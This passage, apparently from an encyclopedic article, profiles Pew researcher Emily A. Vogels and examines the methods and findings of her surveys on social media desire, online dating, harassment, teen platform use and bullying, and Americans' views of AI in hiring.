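# Emily A. Vogels and her survey research on technology at Pew Research Center

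## Education, arrival at Pew and how its surveys are made

Emily A. Vogels is an experimental psychologist who worked as a research associate at Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan US research organisation that runs opinion surveys and takes no policy positions. She had joined by September 2019 and left in early 2024, working on the team that studies the internet and technology. Most of her work was about online dating, harassment, teenagers' use of social media and unequal access to the internet. In 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release, she also worked on three publications about AI. They reported what Americans thought of AI in hiring, how many had used ChatGPT and how many knew how such a system produces its answers.

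Those figures date from the first months in which the public could use a capable chatbot, so they are a natural baseline for later polls. Anyone who cites them or compares them with a newer poll needs to know who the respondents were and how Pew found them.

### Training and dissertation

Vogels earned bachelor's degrees in psychology and human development at the University of Wisconsin–Green Bay in 2013 and a master's in experimental psychology at the University of Wisconsin Oshkosh in 2015. She then moved to Canada for a PhD in psychology at the University of New Brunswick, which she completed in October 2021 under Lucia O'Sullivan. Her journal articles from those years are mostly about pornography, sexual behaviour and body image.

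In *Desires and Disclosures*, written for her doctorate, Vogels (2021) tried to measure how much people want to post on social media, as distinct from how often they post or what they get out of it. She modelled her questions on existing psychological questionnaires about sexual desire and the desire to binge drink. For one item, respondents report on a scale from 0 to 8 how often in the last month they thought about posting something, even if they didn't post it.

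She wrote 31 such items and gave them to adults in the United States and Canada who used Facebook, Twitter, Snapchat or Instagram. She recruited them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, in this case 75 US cents for about twelve minutes. Of the 940 people who finished, she excluded about a quarter, leaving 697, because they had misreported where they lived, failed a question meant to check their attention, or given the same answer all the way down a list.

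Vogels split the 697 at random into two halves, so that she could look for a pattern in one half and test it on the other. In the first half she dropped items that nearly duplicated each other, which cut the list from 31 to 20. She then ran a factor analysis, a technique for finding groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together, and dropped six more items that belonged to no group. The remaining 14 formed four scales:

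- how often a person wants to post
- how much they want to post when something good happens
- how much they want to post when something bad happens
- how much they care about having a following and looking good online, which she called identity

The same four-scale structure fitted the second half well by most of the usual measures.

Scores did not differ by age or gender. People with a strong desire to post also tended to report problematic social media use (a correlation of 0.53). She had expected questions about revealing things about oneself to form a separate scale, but they did not. She had also expected people with privacy worries to feel less desire to post, but they felt slightly more (a correlation of 0.23).

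Vogels had planned to follow this with an experiment on the consequences that people expect from posting. The pandemic made that impractical, so she repeated the survey in June 2020 and compared 648 new respondents with 667 from autumn 2019. She predicted that isolation would have strengthened the desire to post, but overall scores did not change, and two scales fell slightly. The desire to share good events went from 5.55 to 5.30, and the frequency of wanting to post from 4.16 to 3.93. The evidence for these drops is weak, because their p-values (0.032 and 0.033) are above the stricter threshold of 0.0125 that she set elsewhere in the chapter when she tested the four scales one by one. There is firmer evidence that the desire to post about bad events was more strongly correlated with the identity scale in June 2020 than in autumn 2019 (0.65 against 0.54), and with the frequency scale too.

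She acknowledged the study's limits. Different people answered in each round, so the comparison cannot show that any individual changed. The protests over the killing of George Floyd began just as the second round did, and she could not separate their effect from that of the pandemic. Three-quarters of the respondents were White, and she did not ask how badly the pandemic had affected them.

### At Pew

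Vogels was already publishing at Pew when she collected her first round of data in October and November 2019. The earliest Pew item in her dissertation's CV is an article on generations and technology dated 9 September 2019, so she had arrived by then. In the acknowledgements, she thanks her manager, Lee Rainie, for allowing and at times encouraging her to write during the workday. Her name appeared on thirty Pew publications over the next two years. One of them, in June 2021, reported experts' doubts that ethical AI design would become the norm, so she had worked on AI before 2023.

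Pew prints job titles in the acknowledgments of its reports, so a reader can follow the team from one report to the next. The job titles below come from five reports: Vogels, Perrin and Anderson (2020) on social media and politics; Vogels, Gelles-Watnick and Massarat's *Teens, Social Media and Technology 2022*; Rainie, Anderson and colleagues' *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (April 2023); Sidoti and Vogels's *What Americans Know About AI, Cybersecurity and Big Tech* (2023); and, for the last column, Faverio and Sidoti (2025) on teenagers, social media and AI.

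| | Aug 2020 | Aug 2022 | Apr 2023 | Aug 2023 | Dec 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emily A. Vogels | Research associate | Research associate | Research associate | Research associate | – |
| Lee Rainie | Director | Director | Director | Former director | – |
| Monica Anderson | Associate director | Associate director | Associate director | Director | Director |
| Colleen McClain | – | Research associate | Research associate | Research associate | Senior researcher |
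| Andrew Perrin | Research analyst | Former research analyst | – | – | – |

The acknowledgments also roughly show who did what. Pew uses the label "primary researchers" for those chiefly responsible for a report and names everyone else who helped under "research team". Vogels is listed first of three primary researchers on the 2022 teenagers report and fourth of five on the AI hiring report, after Rainie, Anderson and McClain. She shares the August 2023 report on digital knowledge with Olivia Sidoti, then a research assistant, who is listed first.

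The order of names does not simply follow rank. In an April 2020 report on the internet during the pandemic, Vogels, Perrin and colleagues (2020) listed the associate and the analyst ahead of the director. The order may reflect how much each person contributed, but Pew does not explain it, and the credits never show who worded a question or ran an analysis. One survey can also be used for several reports with different lead authors. The May 2023 survey behind the digital knowledge report was also used for a privacy report that October, in which McClain, Faverio and colleagues (2023), in *Acknowledgments*, listed Vogels in the wider research team.

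She probably left Pew in February or early March 2024. Gottfried (2024), in *Acknowledgments*, still listed her as a research associate on 31 January, and Anderson, Faverio and Park (2024), in *Acknowledgments*, listed her as a former one on 11 March. Pew Research Center's staff page *Emily A. Vogels* now gives her title as "Former Research Associate", though its biography is in the present tense. The biography mentions teenagers, online discourse and the digital divide but not AI. Pew's database credits her with 79 items rather than 79 surveys, because Pew also gives bylines for quizzes, fact sheets and short reads (brief articles that report a few results). The public record does not show where she went next.

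### How Pew surveys the public

Vogels's main surveys of adults ran on the American Trends Panel (ATP), Pew's standing panel of randomly recruited US adults who answer surveys online. Pew calls each numbered survey a wave. Wave 127 is used as an example here because Sidoti and Vogels describe its method in full in their digital knowledge report.

Pew recruits panel members by mail. It draws a random sample of households from the US Postal Service's list of delivery addresses, which by one estimate covers as much as 98% of the population, though the figure is in the low 90s in some studies. A mailing asks one randomly chosen adult in each household to complete an online survey, which ends with an invitation to join the panel. In 2020 Pew began sending households that had not responded a paper questionnaire with $5 and a return envelope. Some of those who completed it then received another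 $10 and an invitation to join. Pew gives people without internet access at home a tablet and a wireless connection. Until 2018 Pew recruited by dialling random telephone numbers, and a little under a quarter of the 12,409 people active on the panel in May 2023 had joined that way.

For Wave 127 Pew invited 5,841 panel members. It invited every Hispanic man, non-Hispanic Black man and non-Hispanic Asian adult on the panel, to get more precise figures for these groups, and sampled the rest so that each part of the population had roughly its proper share. Members received $5 to $20 for answering, depending on how hard their group is to reach. Of those invited, 5,101 completed the survey between 15 and 21 May 2023. Pew removed five others whose answers showed signs of carelessness, such as always picking the first option.

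The unadjusted sample still differs from the American adult population. College graduates made up 43% of respondents but only about a third of adults, while people under 30 made up 12% of respondents but about a fifth of adults. Pew corrects for this by weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the adult population. If Pew weighted by age alone, each respondent under 30 would count as about 1.6 people.

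Each panel member starts with a weight that reflects their chance of selection when Pew recruited them. Pew adjusts these weights until the panel matches outside benchmarks, then repeats the adjustment for the people who answered a given wave. Last, it trims the most extreme weights so that no single respondent counts for too much. The benchmarks for age, gender, education and race come from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. Others cover voter registration, party, religion, volunteering and frequency of internet use. The internet use benchmark matters a good deal because an online panel could easily end up with too many heavy internet users.

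Weighting works only if the survey and the benchmark categorize people in the same way, and for gender they may not. In September 2020 Vogels and her colleagues Ashley Amaya and Anna Brown published a piece on how Pew asks respondents about their gender. In May 2021 the three presented a conference paper, *Does adding a third gender option really improve measurement?*, to the American Association for Public Opinion Research. A third option lets some people answer more accurately, but the American Community Survey records only male or female, so it offers no population figure for those who choose the third option. Only 1% of Vogels's own Mechanical Turk sample described themselves as something other than a man or a woman. In a survey the size of Wave 127, that share would be about fifty people, too few for reliable separate figures.

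The Mechanical Turk sample, by contrast, was opt-in. People volunteered for it, so nobody can know what chance any given adult had of being included. About 60% of the 697 participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and Vogels did not weight the sample. This did limited harm because she wanted to know which questions had correlated answers. She defended the choice by citing research that found Mechanical Turk users more varied than student samples and at least as attentive. The same sample would have been a poor basis for estimating what percentage of Americans want to post every day. Pew's reports consist almost entirely of such estimates, which is why it goes to the expense of letters, tablets and cash.

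### Margin of error and response rate

Pew can calculate a margin of sampling error for its results because its recruitment begins with a random draw. This margin is the range around a figure that allows for chance differences between random samples. For Wave 127, it is plus or minus 1.7 percentage points at the 95% confidence level.

A simple random sample of the same size would do better. For a result near 50%, where the margin is widest, the formula is

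margin = 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n) = 0.98 / √n

With n = 5,101 this gives 1.4 points. Turning the formula round shows how large a simple random sample would have a margin of 1.7 points:

n = (0.98 / 0.017)² ≈ 3,300

The 5,101 respondents give about as much precision as a simple random sample of 3,300 would. (Pew rounds its margin of error, so the true number could be anywhere from 3,100 to 3,500.) The difference comes from unequal weights. When some answers count for much more than others, the result depends more heavily on fewer people, so it varies more with who happens to be sampled.

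The margin of error is larger for smaller groups. In this survey, it is 4.8 points for the 626 respondents under 30 and 3.2 points for the 1,227 aged 65 and over. The margin for the difference between the two groups is about 5.8 points (the square root of 4.8² + 3.2²), so a four-point difference between them could be due to chance.

The figure most likely to alarm a reader is the cumulative response rate, the share of people originally approached who end up answering, after refusals and dropouts at every stage. For Wave 127 Pew puts it at 3%. The 87% who answered the wave were the last link in a chain:

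| Stage | Share who remained |
|---|---|
| Answered the recruitment survey | 12% |
| Agreed to join the panel when invited | 71% |
| Were still active when Wave 127 began | 48% |
| Answered Wave 127 | 87% |

Multiplied together, these rounded figures come to 3.6%. Pew's lower number presumably comes from the unrounded ones.

A response rate of 3% does not by itself show that the results are biased. Before weighting, the bias in a percentage equals the share of people who did not answer multiplied by the difference between respondents and nonrespondents. Suppose that 30% of respondents have used some product. If 30% of nonrespondents have used it too, the survey's estimate is correct. If only 20% of them have, the estimate is almost ten points too high. A survey with a 50% response rate would have a larger error, 15 points, if the two groups differed by 30 points.

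A low response rate removes the protection against such differences. When 90% of people answer, the missing tenth cannot move the result far, whatever they think. At 3%, the result depends almost entirely on the assumption that, once Pew has weighted for age, education, internet use and other characteristics, the people who answer resemble the people who don't. A sceptic could fairly object that staying on a panel for years is also a kind of volunteering, and that the ATP differs less from an opt-in sample than the word "random" suggests. Still, nobody can choose to sign up for the ATP, and Pew knows at which stage it lost people and can adjust for part of the loss.

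People who agree to fill in online questionnaires month after month may well be more at ease with new software than others of the same age and education, which would be a particular problem for surveys about technology. The free tablets and the weighting for internet use should remove some of that difference. Any remaining difference would raise figures such as the share of adults who have tried a chatbot, and the 1.7-point margin of error does not account for it.

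## Surveys of online dating, harassment and teenagers, 2019 to 2022

### Online dating

One of Vogels's early reports, *The Virtues and Downsides of Online Dating*, came out in February 2020. Anderson, Vogels and Turner (2020) found that 30% of American adults had ever used a dating site or app, and 11% had done so in the past year. Online dating had led to a marriage or committed relationship for 12% of adults.

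The 4,860 respondents answered between 16 and 28 October 2019. Pew wanted enough lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents to report on them separately, so in addition to 4,458 members of its American Trends Panel, it invited 1,429 lesbian, gay and bisexual members of KnowledgePanel, a similar panel run by the polling company Ipsos. It also invited a high proportion of the single panel members who were looking for a relationship. Online daters were therefore heavily overrepresented, making up 43% of respondents (2,094 people) before weighting and 30% after. Because the weights were so uneven, the margin of error was 2.1 points, about what a simple random sample of 2,200 people would give.

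In the report, 60% of women aged 18 to 34 who had used a dating site or app said that someone had kept contacting them after they said they were not interested, and 57% had received a sexually explicit message or image they had not asked for. Of these users, 44% had been called an offensive name and 19% had been threatened with physical harm, roughly twice the rate of threats among male users of the same age. About half of all adults under 30 had never dated online, so the percentages among all young women would be much lower.

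It is harder to tell how fast online dating had grown. In 2013 only 11% of adults told Pew that they had ever tried it. In 2015 the figure was 15%, as Colleen McClain of Pew said in an Associated Press story carried by This Is Tucson. Pew ran the 2013 survey by telephone and the 2019 survey online, and it changed the wording of some questions. Some people who would report online dating on a web form may deny it to a telephone interviewer. Members of a web panel may also be more inclined to date online than other people of the same age. Either effect would exaggerate the rise, including the rise since 2015, because that year's figure also predates the switch to the web. Anderson and colleagues still concluded that online dating had grown, which is hard to doubt when the share nearly tripled in six years, but it is unclear how much of the 15-point gap between 2015 and 2019 was real growth.

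Comparing 2019 with 2022 is safer because Pew used the same panels and the same question. In *From Looking for Love to Swiping the Field*, McClain and Gelles-Watnick (2023) reported on a July 2022 survey of 6,034 adults. The share who had ever dated online was 30%, the same as in 2019. Among adults under 30, it was 53%, up from 48% in 2019, but that difference could be due to chance. Vogels is not listed as an author of the report, though Deseret News credited her and McClain with a sentence from Pew's accompanying short read.

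| Among people who had ever dated online | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Received an explicit message or image they had not asked for | 35% | 38% |
| Unwanted contact after saying they were not interested | 37% | 30% |
| Offensive name-calling | 28% | 24% |
| Threat of physical harm | 9% | 6% |
| Very or somewhat positive experience overall | 57% | 53% |

The clearest change is the seven-point drop in unwanted contact. If the margin of error for users was about the same in 2022 as in 2019 (3.6 points), the margin for the difference is about five points. McClain and Gelles-Watnick treated the four-point drop in positive experiences as no change. They also split women into age groups at 50 instead of 35, so their report has no new figure to compare with the 60% of young women who had received unwanted contact.

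### Online harassment

Vogels is the only named author of Pew's next harassment study, which covered the whole internet and had a much larger sample. Pew invited 11,506 panel members between 8 and 13 September 2020, and 10,093 answered, giving a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points. In *The State of Online Harassment*, Vogels (2021) counted people as targets if they had ever experienced at least one of six behaviours online, whether or not they would call it harassment.

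| Behaviour | Share of adults, 2020 | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive name-calling | 31% | Less severe |
| Purposeful embarrassment | 26% | Less severe |
| Physical threats | 14% | More severe |
| Stalking | 11% | More severe |
| Sexual harassment | 11% | More severe |
| Harassment over a sustained period | 11% | More severe |

Anyone who has experienced any of the last four behaviours even once is in the "more severe" group. The "less severe" group is people who have experienced name-calling or embarrassment but nothing else on the list.

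Altogether 41% of adults were targets, exactly the share that Pew had found in 2017. On that figure alone, nothing had changed in almost four years. The breakdown was quite different:

| Share of all adults | 2014 | 2017 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the six behaviours | 35% | 41% | 41% |
| More severe harassment | 15% | 18% | 25% |
| Less severe harassment only (by subtraction) | 20% | 23% | 16% |
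| More than one of the six behaviours | 16% | 19% | 28% |

In 2017 most targets of online harassment had experienced only name-calling or embarrassment, but by 2020 about six in ten had experienced something worse. This change is too large to be due to chance. The 2017 survey had 4,248 respondents (The Washington Times, 2017), drawn from the same panel as the 2020 survey. Even if its margin of error was three points, the margin for the difference between the two surveys would be about 3.4 points, about half the seven-point rise in severe harassment.

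Apart from chance, the results could mislead because the questions cover a person's whole life and use terms such as "sexually harassed", which respondents must interpret for themselves. The share of women reporting sexual harassment online doubled, from 8% to 16%, and Vogels noted that the data could not show why. Some women may have come to see old experiences differently. One possible sign of this is that 43% of targets called their most recent experience "online harassment", seven points more than in 2017. But targets in 2020 were also more likely to say that their latest incident had involved severe or multiple behaviours, which suggests that the incidents themselves had got worse.

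Anyone quoting the report has to watch what each percentage is a percentage of. Three-quarters of targets said their most recent experience took place on social media. Targets were 41% of adults, so

0.75 × 0.41 ≈ 0.31

and 31% of all adults had their latest experience of harassment there. Vogels gave both figures. It would be wrong to say that 75% of Americans have experienced harassment on social media. Nor is the 31% a count of everyone to whom it has ever happened there, because the question was only about the latest incident. That incident need not be recent, either, although Pew introduced a short read by Vogels, in *Online harassment occurs most often on social media*, with a line about adults who had "recently faced" harassment.

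Half of the targets of harassment thought their political views were a reason for it. That group made up 20% of all adults, up from 14% in 2017. A third of targets cited their gender (14% of adults), and 29% cited their race or ethnicity (12% of adults).

Men were slightly more likely than women to have been harassed online (43% against 38%), mainly because more of them reported name-calling and threats. Women were about three times as likely to report sexual harassment (16% against 5%), and the figure was 33% among women under 35. Among those who had been harassed, 34% of women and 14% of men found their latest experience extremely or very upsetting. The differences by age were larger. Among adults under 30, 64% had been harassed and 48% had experienced severe harassment, compared with 26% and 12% of those aged 50 and over.

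Pew published an interview with Vogels, *What we've learned about online harassment*, alongside the report. She stressed that severe harassment had risen much faster since 2017 than in the three years before. Asked whether harassment was becoming normalised, she answered, "It is commonplace." She was more hesitant to link the rise in political harassment to the 2020 election, and pointed out that hostility between the parties had been growing for years.

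Younger adults spend more time online, and Pew's earlier work on teenagers had linked time online to harassment, but Vogels said there was not quite enough evidence to call this the cause of the age gap in harassment. Men were more likely to report that their latest harassment happened in an online game, but Pew had not asked who played, so the figures cannot show whether male players have a worse time than female ones.

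She also cautioned that Pew did not ask people who do not use the internet about harassment. The count would therefore miss anyone who gave up the internet after being harassed. The effect on the total is probably small. Only 4% of adults in the 2019 dating survey did not use the internet, and even if a quarter of them had once been targets, the total would rise by one percentage point. A more common response to harassment, as she mentioned, is to leave a particular platform or delete an account. Pew still counts those people as targets, but leaving may have reduced the harassment they faced afterward.

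A more basic objection to the 41% figure is that it counts a single insult together with months of stalking. Many respondents would presumably agree, since 36% of those targeted said they would not call their latest experience online harassment and another 21% were unsure. The 43% who did call it that make up only 18% of all adults.

The severity split largely answers the objection. A reader who thinks name-calling too trivial to count can ignore the 41% and use the 25%. The split also partly matches how upset people were. Among targets whose latest experience included a severe behaviour, 36% found it extremely or very upsetting, compared with 17% of those who had met only the milder kinds. But the split sorts behaviours by type, not by harm. A threat shouted by a stranger during a game counts as severe, while a deliberate humiliation in front of everyone a person knows may not. Most people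 in the severe group were not very upset by their latest experience, and some in the other group were. The 25% is a better measure of serious harassment than the 41%, but it is not a count of people who suffered serious harm.

The closest newer figures come from the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and runs an annual survey on online hate. In ADL's *Online Hate and Harassment* (2023), 52% of adults reported harassment at some point in their lives, up from 40% a year earlier. A rise in harassment alone is unlikely to explain this jump, because one in five of the people who had never been harassed would have had to experience it for the first time that year.

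In ADL's *Online Hate and Harassment* (2024), 22% of adults reported severe harassment on social media in the past year, up from 18% in 2023. Pew's figure of 25% covers harassment anywhere online and at any time in a person's life. The samples also differ. The Jerusalem Post (2024) reported that YouGov surveyed 2,479 adults for ADL, and YouGov's panel is opt-in. The ADL figures are some evidence that severe harassment kept rising after 2020, but they cannot be used to extend Pew's series.

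### The pandemic, "cancel culture" and expert opinion

Pew used the September 2020 survey again for a May 2021 report on "cancel culture", to which Vogels also contributed. Respondents who had heard of the phrase explained in their own words what it meant to them. In April 2020, she had worked on a survey about the internet during the first weeks of the pandemic, and 53% of adults surveyed said the internet had been essential to them personally.

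Both of these used Pew's random panel. Vogels also worked on several canvassings of experts, including one in which most respondents doubted that ethical AI design would become the norm. For these, Pew and Elon University invited technologists, academics and others to answer questions about the future and published many of their written replies. There is no list of all experts from which to draw a random sample, and those with strong views may be more likely to reply. A percentage from a canvassing therefore describes only the people who answered, so the canvassings are useful mainly for their written arguments.

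### Teenagers

Vogels's two 2022 reports on teenagers are based on the same survey. Ipsos surveyed 1,316 Americans aged 13 to 17 online between 14 April and 4 May, and the margin of error was 3.2 points. It recruited them through parents in its KnowledgePanel, so the results represent teenagers who live with a parent. One parent of each teenager also answered questions.

In the August report, Vogels and colleagues looked at which platforms teenagers used. YouTube was the most widely used (95%), followed by TikTok (67%), Instagram (62%) and Snapchat (59%). Facebook use had fallen from 71% in 2014–15 to 32%. Almost half of teenagers (46%) said they were online "almost constantly", up from 24%, and 35% said they used at least one of the five largest platforms that often. A little over a third thought they spent too much time on social media, and 54% said it would be hard to give up.

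In focus groups Pew held before the survey, teenagers mentioned the pandemic as an influence on where they spent their time. Vogels told *The Wall Street Journal* that teenagers, unable to meet in person, "were looking to see where their friends were going online" (quoted in ETCentric's *Pew*, 2022). Focus groups are good for finding such explanations but cannot show how many teenagers they apply to. ETCentric also reported an objection by the technology site TechCrunch that YouTube's 95% is misleading as a social media figure because many people only watch videos there.

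Pew has since repeated many of the questions, again through Ipsos. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) covers 1,458 teenagers surveyed in September and October 2025.

| Share of teenagers aged 13 to 17 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Use Snapchat | 59% | 55% |
| Use Facebook | 32% | 31% |
| Use Twitter (now X) | 23% | 16% |
| Use WhatsApp | 17% | 24% |
| Online almost constantly | 46% | 40% |
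| On at least one of five major platforms almost constantly | 35% | 36% |

YouTube still reached about nine in ten teenagers, and use of TikTok and Instagram had changed little. The share on TikTok almost constantly rose from 16% to 21%. But several of the 2022 figures are now out of date. Use of X fell by seven points and use of WhatsApp rose by as much. The share online almost constantly fell by six points, slightly more than the 4.6 points that chance could explain.

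The December report was about bullying. In Pew Research Center's *Teens and Cyberbullying 2022* (2022), for which Vogels was the only primary researcher, 46% of teenagers had experienced at least one of six behaviours online or on their phone, and 28% had experienced more than one:

- offensive name-calling (32%)
- false rumours (22%)
- explicit images they had not asked for (17%)
- someone other than a parent constantly asking where they were, what they were doing or who they were with (15%)
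- physical threats (10%)
- someone sharing explicit images of them without their consent (7%)

Girls aged 15 to 17 had the highest overall rate, at 54%, compared with 44% of boys the same age. When Pew asked about possible reasons, teenagers most often chose their physical appearance (15% of all teenagers, or 31% of those who had been bullied). Teenagers who were online almost constantly were more likely to have been bullied than those online less often (53% against 40%). As with adults, this difference does not show that time online caused the bullying.

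The 46% of teenagers is hard to compare with the 41% of adults because only name-calling and physical threats are on both lists in much the same form. Pew warned against comparing the teenage figure with its 2018 survey of teenagers. In 2018 respondents ticked all the behaviours that applied from a list, whereas in 2022 they answered yes or no to each one. People can easily skip an item on a list, so the newer format may produce more yeses even if teenagers' experiences haven't changed.

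The Day's *Survey* (2022), a newspaper article on the results, reported this warning from Vogels and Monica Anderson. It also quoted Vogels as saying that half of teenagers thought criminal charges "would be an extremely effective tactic" and that 66% thought their parents were doing "an excellent or very good job" on online harassment. Both quotations are a little stronger than the published results. Half of teenagers said that criminal charges would "help a lot", and the 66% includes everyone who rated parents as good or excellent, with only about a fifth choosing excellent.

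Pew's latest figures on bullying come from the same autumn 2025 survey as its newer figures on platforms. In *Teens’ Experiences on TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat*, Faverio, Park and Gottfried (2026) asked users of each platform whether they had experienced name-calling, rumours or physical threats there. At least one had happened to 27% of Snapchat users and to about a fifth of users on Instagram and on TikTok. Since 55% of teenagers used Snapchat, about 15% of all teenagers had experienced at least one of these behaviours there. That is far below the earlier 46%, but the newer figure covers half as many behaviours and only one app, so the difference is not evidence that bullying has declined.

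## The survey on AI in hiring and at work, 2022 to 2023

Pew published Vogels's first AI report of 2023 on 20 April, based on a survey it ran from 12 to 18 December 2022. The survey began less than two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Pew invited all 12,448 active members of its American Trends Panel, and 11,004 answered, giving a margin of error of 1.4 percentage points.

Vogels was one of five primary researchers, along with Rainie, Anderson, McClain and Risa Gelles-Watnick. Her colleague Rakesh Kochhar used the same survey that July in Pew Research Center's *Which U.S. Workers Are More Exposed to AI on Their Jobs?* The report's acknowledgments list Vogels in the research team.

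### Which uses people accept

Pew asked about thirteen things an employer might do with AI, including three involving face recognition. Only two of the thirteen uses had more supporters than opponents.

| Employer's use of AI | Favour | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking attendance by face recognition | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| Monitoring driving on company trips | 43% | 34% | 23% |
| Analysing how retail workers deal with customers | 34% | 37% | 28% |
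| Evaluating how well people do their jobs | 31% | 39% | 29% |
| Reviewing job applications | 28% | 41% | 30% |
| Recording what people do on work computers | 27% | 51% | 22% |
| Tracking breaks by face recognition | 25% | 52% | 22% |
| Helping to decide who gets promoted | 22% | 47% | 30% |
| Tracking when office workers are at their desks | 20% | 56% | 24% |
| Tracking workers' movements | 15% | 61% | 23% |
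| Helping to decide who is fired | 14% | 55% | 29% |
| Analysing facial expressions | 9% | 70% | 20% |
| Making a final hiring decision | 7% | 71% | 22% |

Rainie and colleagues connected the hiring results to earlier Pew research, in which people were uncomfortable leaving a final decision to a computer program. This is consistent with opposition being 30 points higher to AI making the final hiring choice than to AI reviewing applications. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because 61% also opposed using AI to track workers' movements, which doesn't involve the system making a decision.

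Support also seems to depend on what the employer is watching. Support for face recognition was 45% for tracking attendance and 9% for analysing facial expressions, though the technology is much the same. Doubts about accuracy do not fully explain the gap, because more people favoured than opposed its use for attendance even though about half of adults (53%) thought it would mistake one worker for another. One plausible reason is that employers have always recorded who turned up for work, whereas analysing expressions means guessing at what someone feels. People may be more willing to accept monitoring of driving than of walking around the workplace because bad driving endangers others. Pew did not ask why people favoured or opposed each use, so these explanations are guesses.

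People with jobs were more opposed to monitoring than people without them. Among full-time workers, 68% opposed tracking workers' movements, compared with 54% of those not working.

Between 20% and 30% of adults were not sure about each use, which is unsurprising when 61% had heard nothing at all about AI in hiring. The report says that people who knew more were more supportive, and that is true of reviewing applications:

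| Heard about AI in hiring | Favour AI reviewing applications | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lot | 43% | 44% | 13% |
| A little | 37% | 42% | 21% |
| Nothing at all | 21% | 41% | 37% |

But opposition was about the same in all three groups. Better-informed people were more often in favour and less often unsure. They also differed in other ways, such as being younger and better educated on average, so the table cannot show that learning about AI changes anyone's mind.

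### Why most people would not want to apply

Pew asked people to imagine they were looking for work and say whether they would want to apply to an employer that uses AI to help make hiring decisions. Two-thirds (66%) said no and 32% said yes. Unlike the questions in the first table, this one had no "not sure" option, so people without a firm view had to choose a side or skip the question, and only 2% skipped it. Some of the 66% therefore probably said no out of unease about something unfamiliar. Among people who had heard nothing about AI in hiring, 71% said no, compared with 52% of those who had heard a lot.

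Asked whether AI would be better or worse than humans at treating all applicants the same way, 47% said better and only 15% said worse. This seems hard to reconcile with the 66%, but the two groups could overlap by as little as 13% of adults, since 66 and 47 add up to 113.

Still, someone can hold both views without contradiction, because being treated the same as everyone else is not the same as being judged well. On the more personal parts of hiring, people expected AI to do worse:

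| Compared with humans, AI would be | Better | Worse | About the same | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating all applicants in the same way | 47% | 15% | 14% | 23% |
| Identifying well-qualified applicants | 27% | 23% | 26% | 23% |
| Seeing potential in people who don't quite fit the job description | 17% | 44% | 14% | 25% |
| Working out who would get on with co-workers | 13% | 43% | 16% | 28% |

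Pew also asked people to give their main reason in their own words and sorted the replies into categories. Of those who would not want to apply, 44% said AI would miss the human side of hiring. Another 10% mentioned mistakes or design flaws, such as screening out good candidates, and only 3% mentioned bias or discrimination. A man in his 40s complained that to AI he was "just a series of keywords". He objected to being treated like everyone else, so more consistency would not win him over.

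Among the 32% of adults who would apply, the most common reason was fairness, given by 28%. A much larger group, 66%, would not apply. Of all adults, about 29% gave the human side as a reason not to apply (0.66 × 0.44), and about 9% gave fairness as a reason to apply (0.32 × 0.28). Around three in ten in each group gave no reason or said they didn't know.

Differences by education also suggest that the two views go together. College graduates were more likely than people with a high school education or less to think AI would treat applicants alike (56% compared with 37%). They were also about 20 points more likely to think it would be worse at seeing potential.

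### What a hypothetical answer can predict

The 66% reflects what respondents said they would want to do, with no salary or rent to weigh against it. It is not a forecast that two-thirds of applicants will avoid employers that use AI. Only 26% of respondents had applied for a job in the past year, so most were imagining a situation they had not recently been in. Among those who said they would want to apply, 14% explained that AI would not stop them or did not matter to them. One woman in her 20s wrote, "Because I need a job if I am applying."

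Avoiding AI also requires knowing which employers use it and having others to choose from. WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026) describes a national survey of hiring managers in which 65% said that AI automatically rejects some applicants before a human sees them. The 73% is a loose measure, because "use AI in hiring decisions" could mean anything from sorting applications to choosing whom to hire. But if it is even roughly right, an applicant who refused to deal with such employers would rule out most of the job market.

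The answers are more useful for predicting which policies would be popular. A rule requiring a person to make the final hiring decision would probably have wide support, while a ban on monitoring company drivers probably would not. Researchers could learn how applicants behave by advertising similar jobs with and without a notice that AI screens applications, then counting the applicants for each.

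### Racial bias in hiring

About eight in ten adults (79%) said that racial or ethnic bias in hiring was a major or minor problem. Pew asked only these people what would happen if employers used AI more, and 53% of them expected the problem to get better, 13% expected it to get worse and 32% expected no change. It would be wrong to say that most Americans expect AI to reduce bias in hiring. The share of all adults who called bias a problem and expected AI to improve it was

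0.79 × 0.53 ≈ 0.42

or 42%, a figure that the report also gives. Most of the optimists were tentative, choosing "probably" over "definitely", and Pew again offered no "not sure" option.

The filter also affects comparisons by race. The last two columns below are calculated from the published percentages and use everyone in each group as the base.

| | Bias is a problem | Of these, AI would make it better | Of these, AI would make it worse | Better, share of whole group | Worse, share of whole group |
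|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 76% | 54% | 12% | 41% | 9% |
| Black | 90% | 47% | 20% | 42% | 18% |
| Hispanic | 78% | 54% | 13% | 42% | 10% |
| Asian | 89% | 64% | 12% | 57% | 11% |

Among those who called bias a problem, Black adults were less optimistic than White adults. But a larger share of Black adults saw a problem, so as a share of each whole group, optimists were equally common and pessimists were about twice as common among Black adults. The figures for Asian adults are less certain because they come from only 371 people, mostly English speakers, and have a margin of error of 7 points.

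These figures exclude anyone who thought hiring was fair but feared that AI would make it biased, because Pew did not ask them the follow-up question. The answers are also only expectations, so they are not evidence of whether AI hiring tools actually discriminate.

### Effects on workers and on oneself

Sixty-two percent of adults expected AI in the workplace to have a major impact on workers generally over the next 20 years, but only 28% expected a major impact on themselves. An obvious explanation is that many respondents had no job. In the weighted sample, 60% worked full or part time, 21% were retired, 7% were unable to work because of a disability, and 11% were otherwise out of work.

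A chart in Rainie, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Appendix A*, breaks the answers down by employment status, but the overall figures are enough to set a limit. Suppose that nobody without a job expected a major personal impact. All of the 28% would then be workers, and the share among workers would be

0.28 / 0.60 ≈ 0.47

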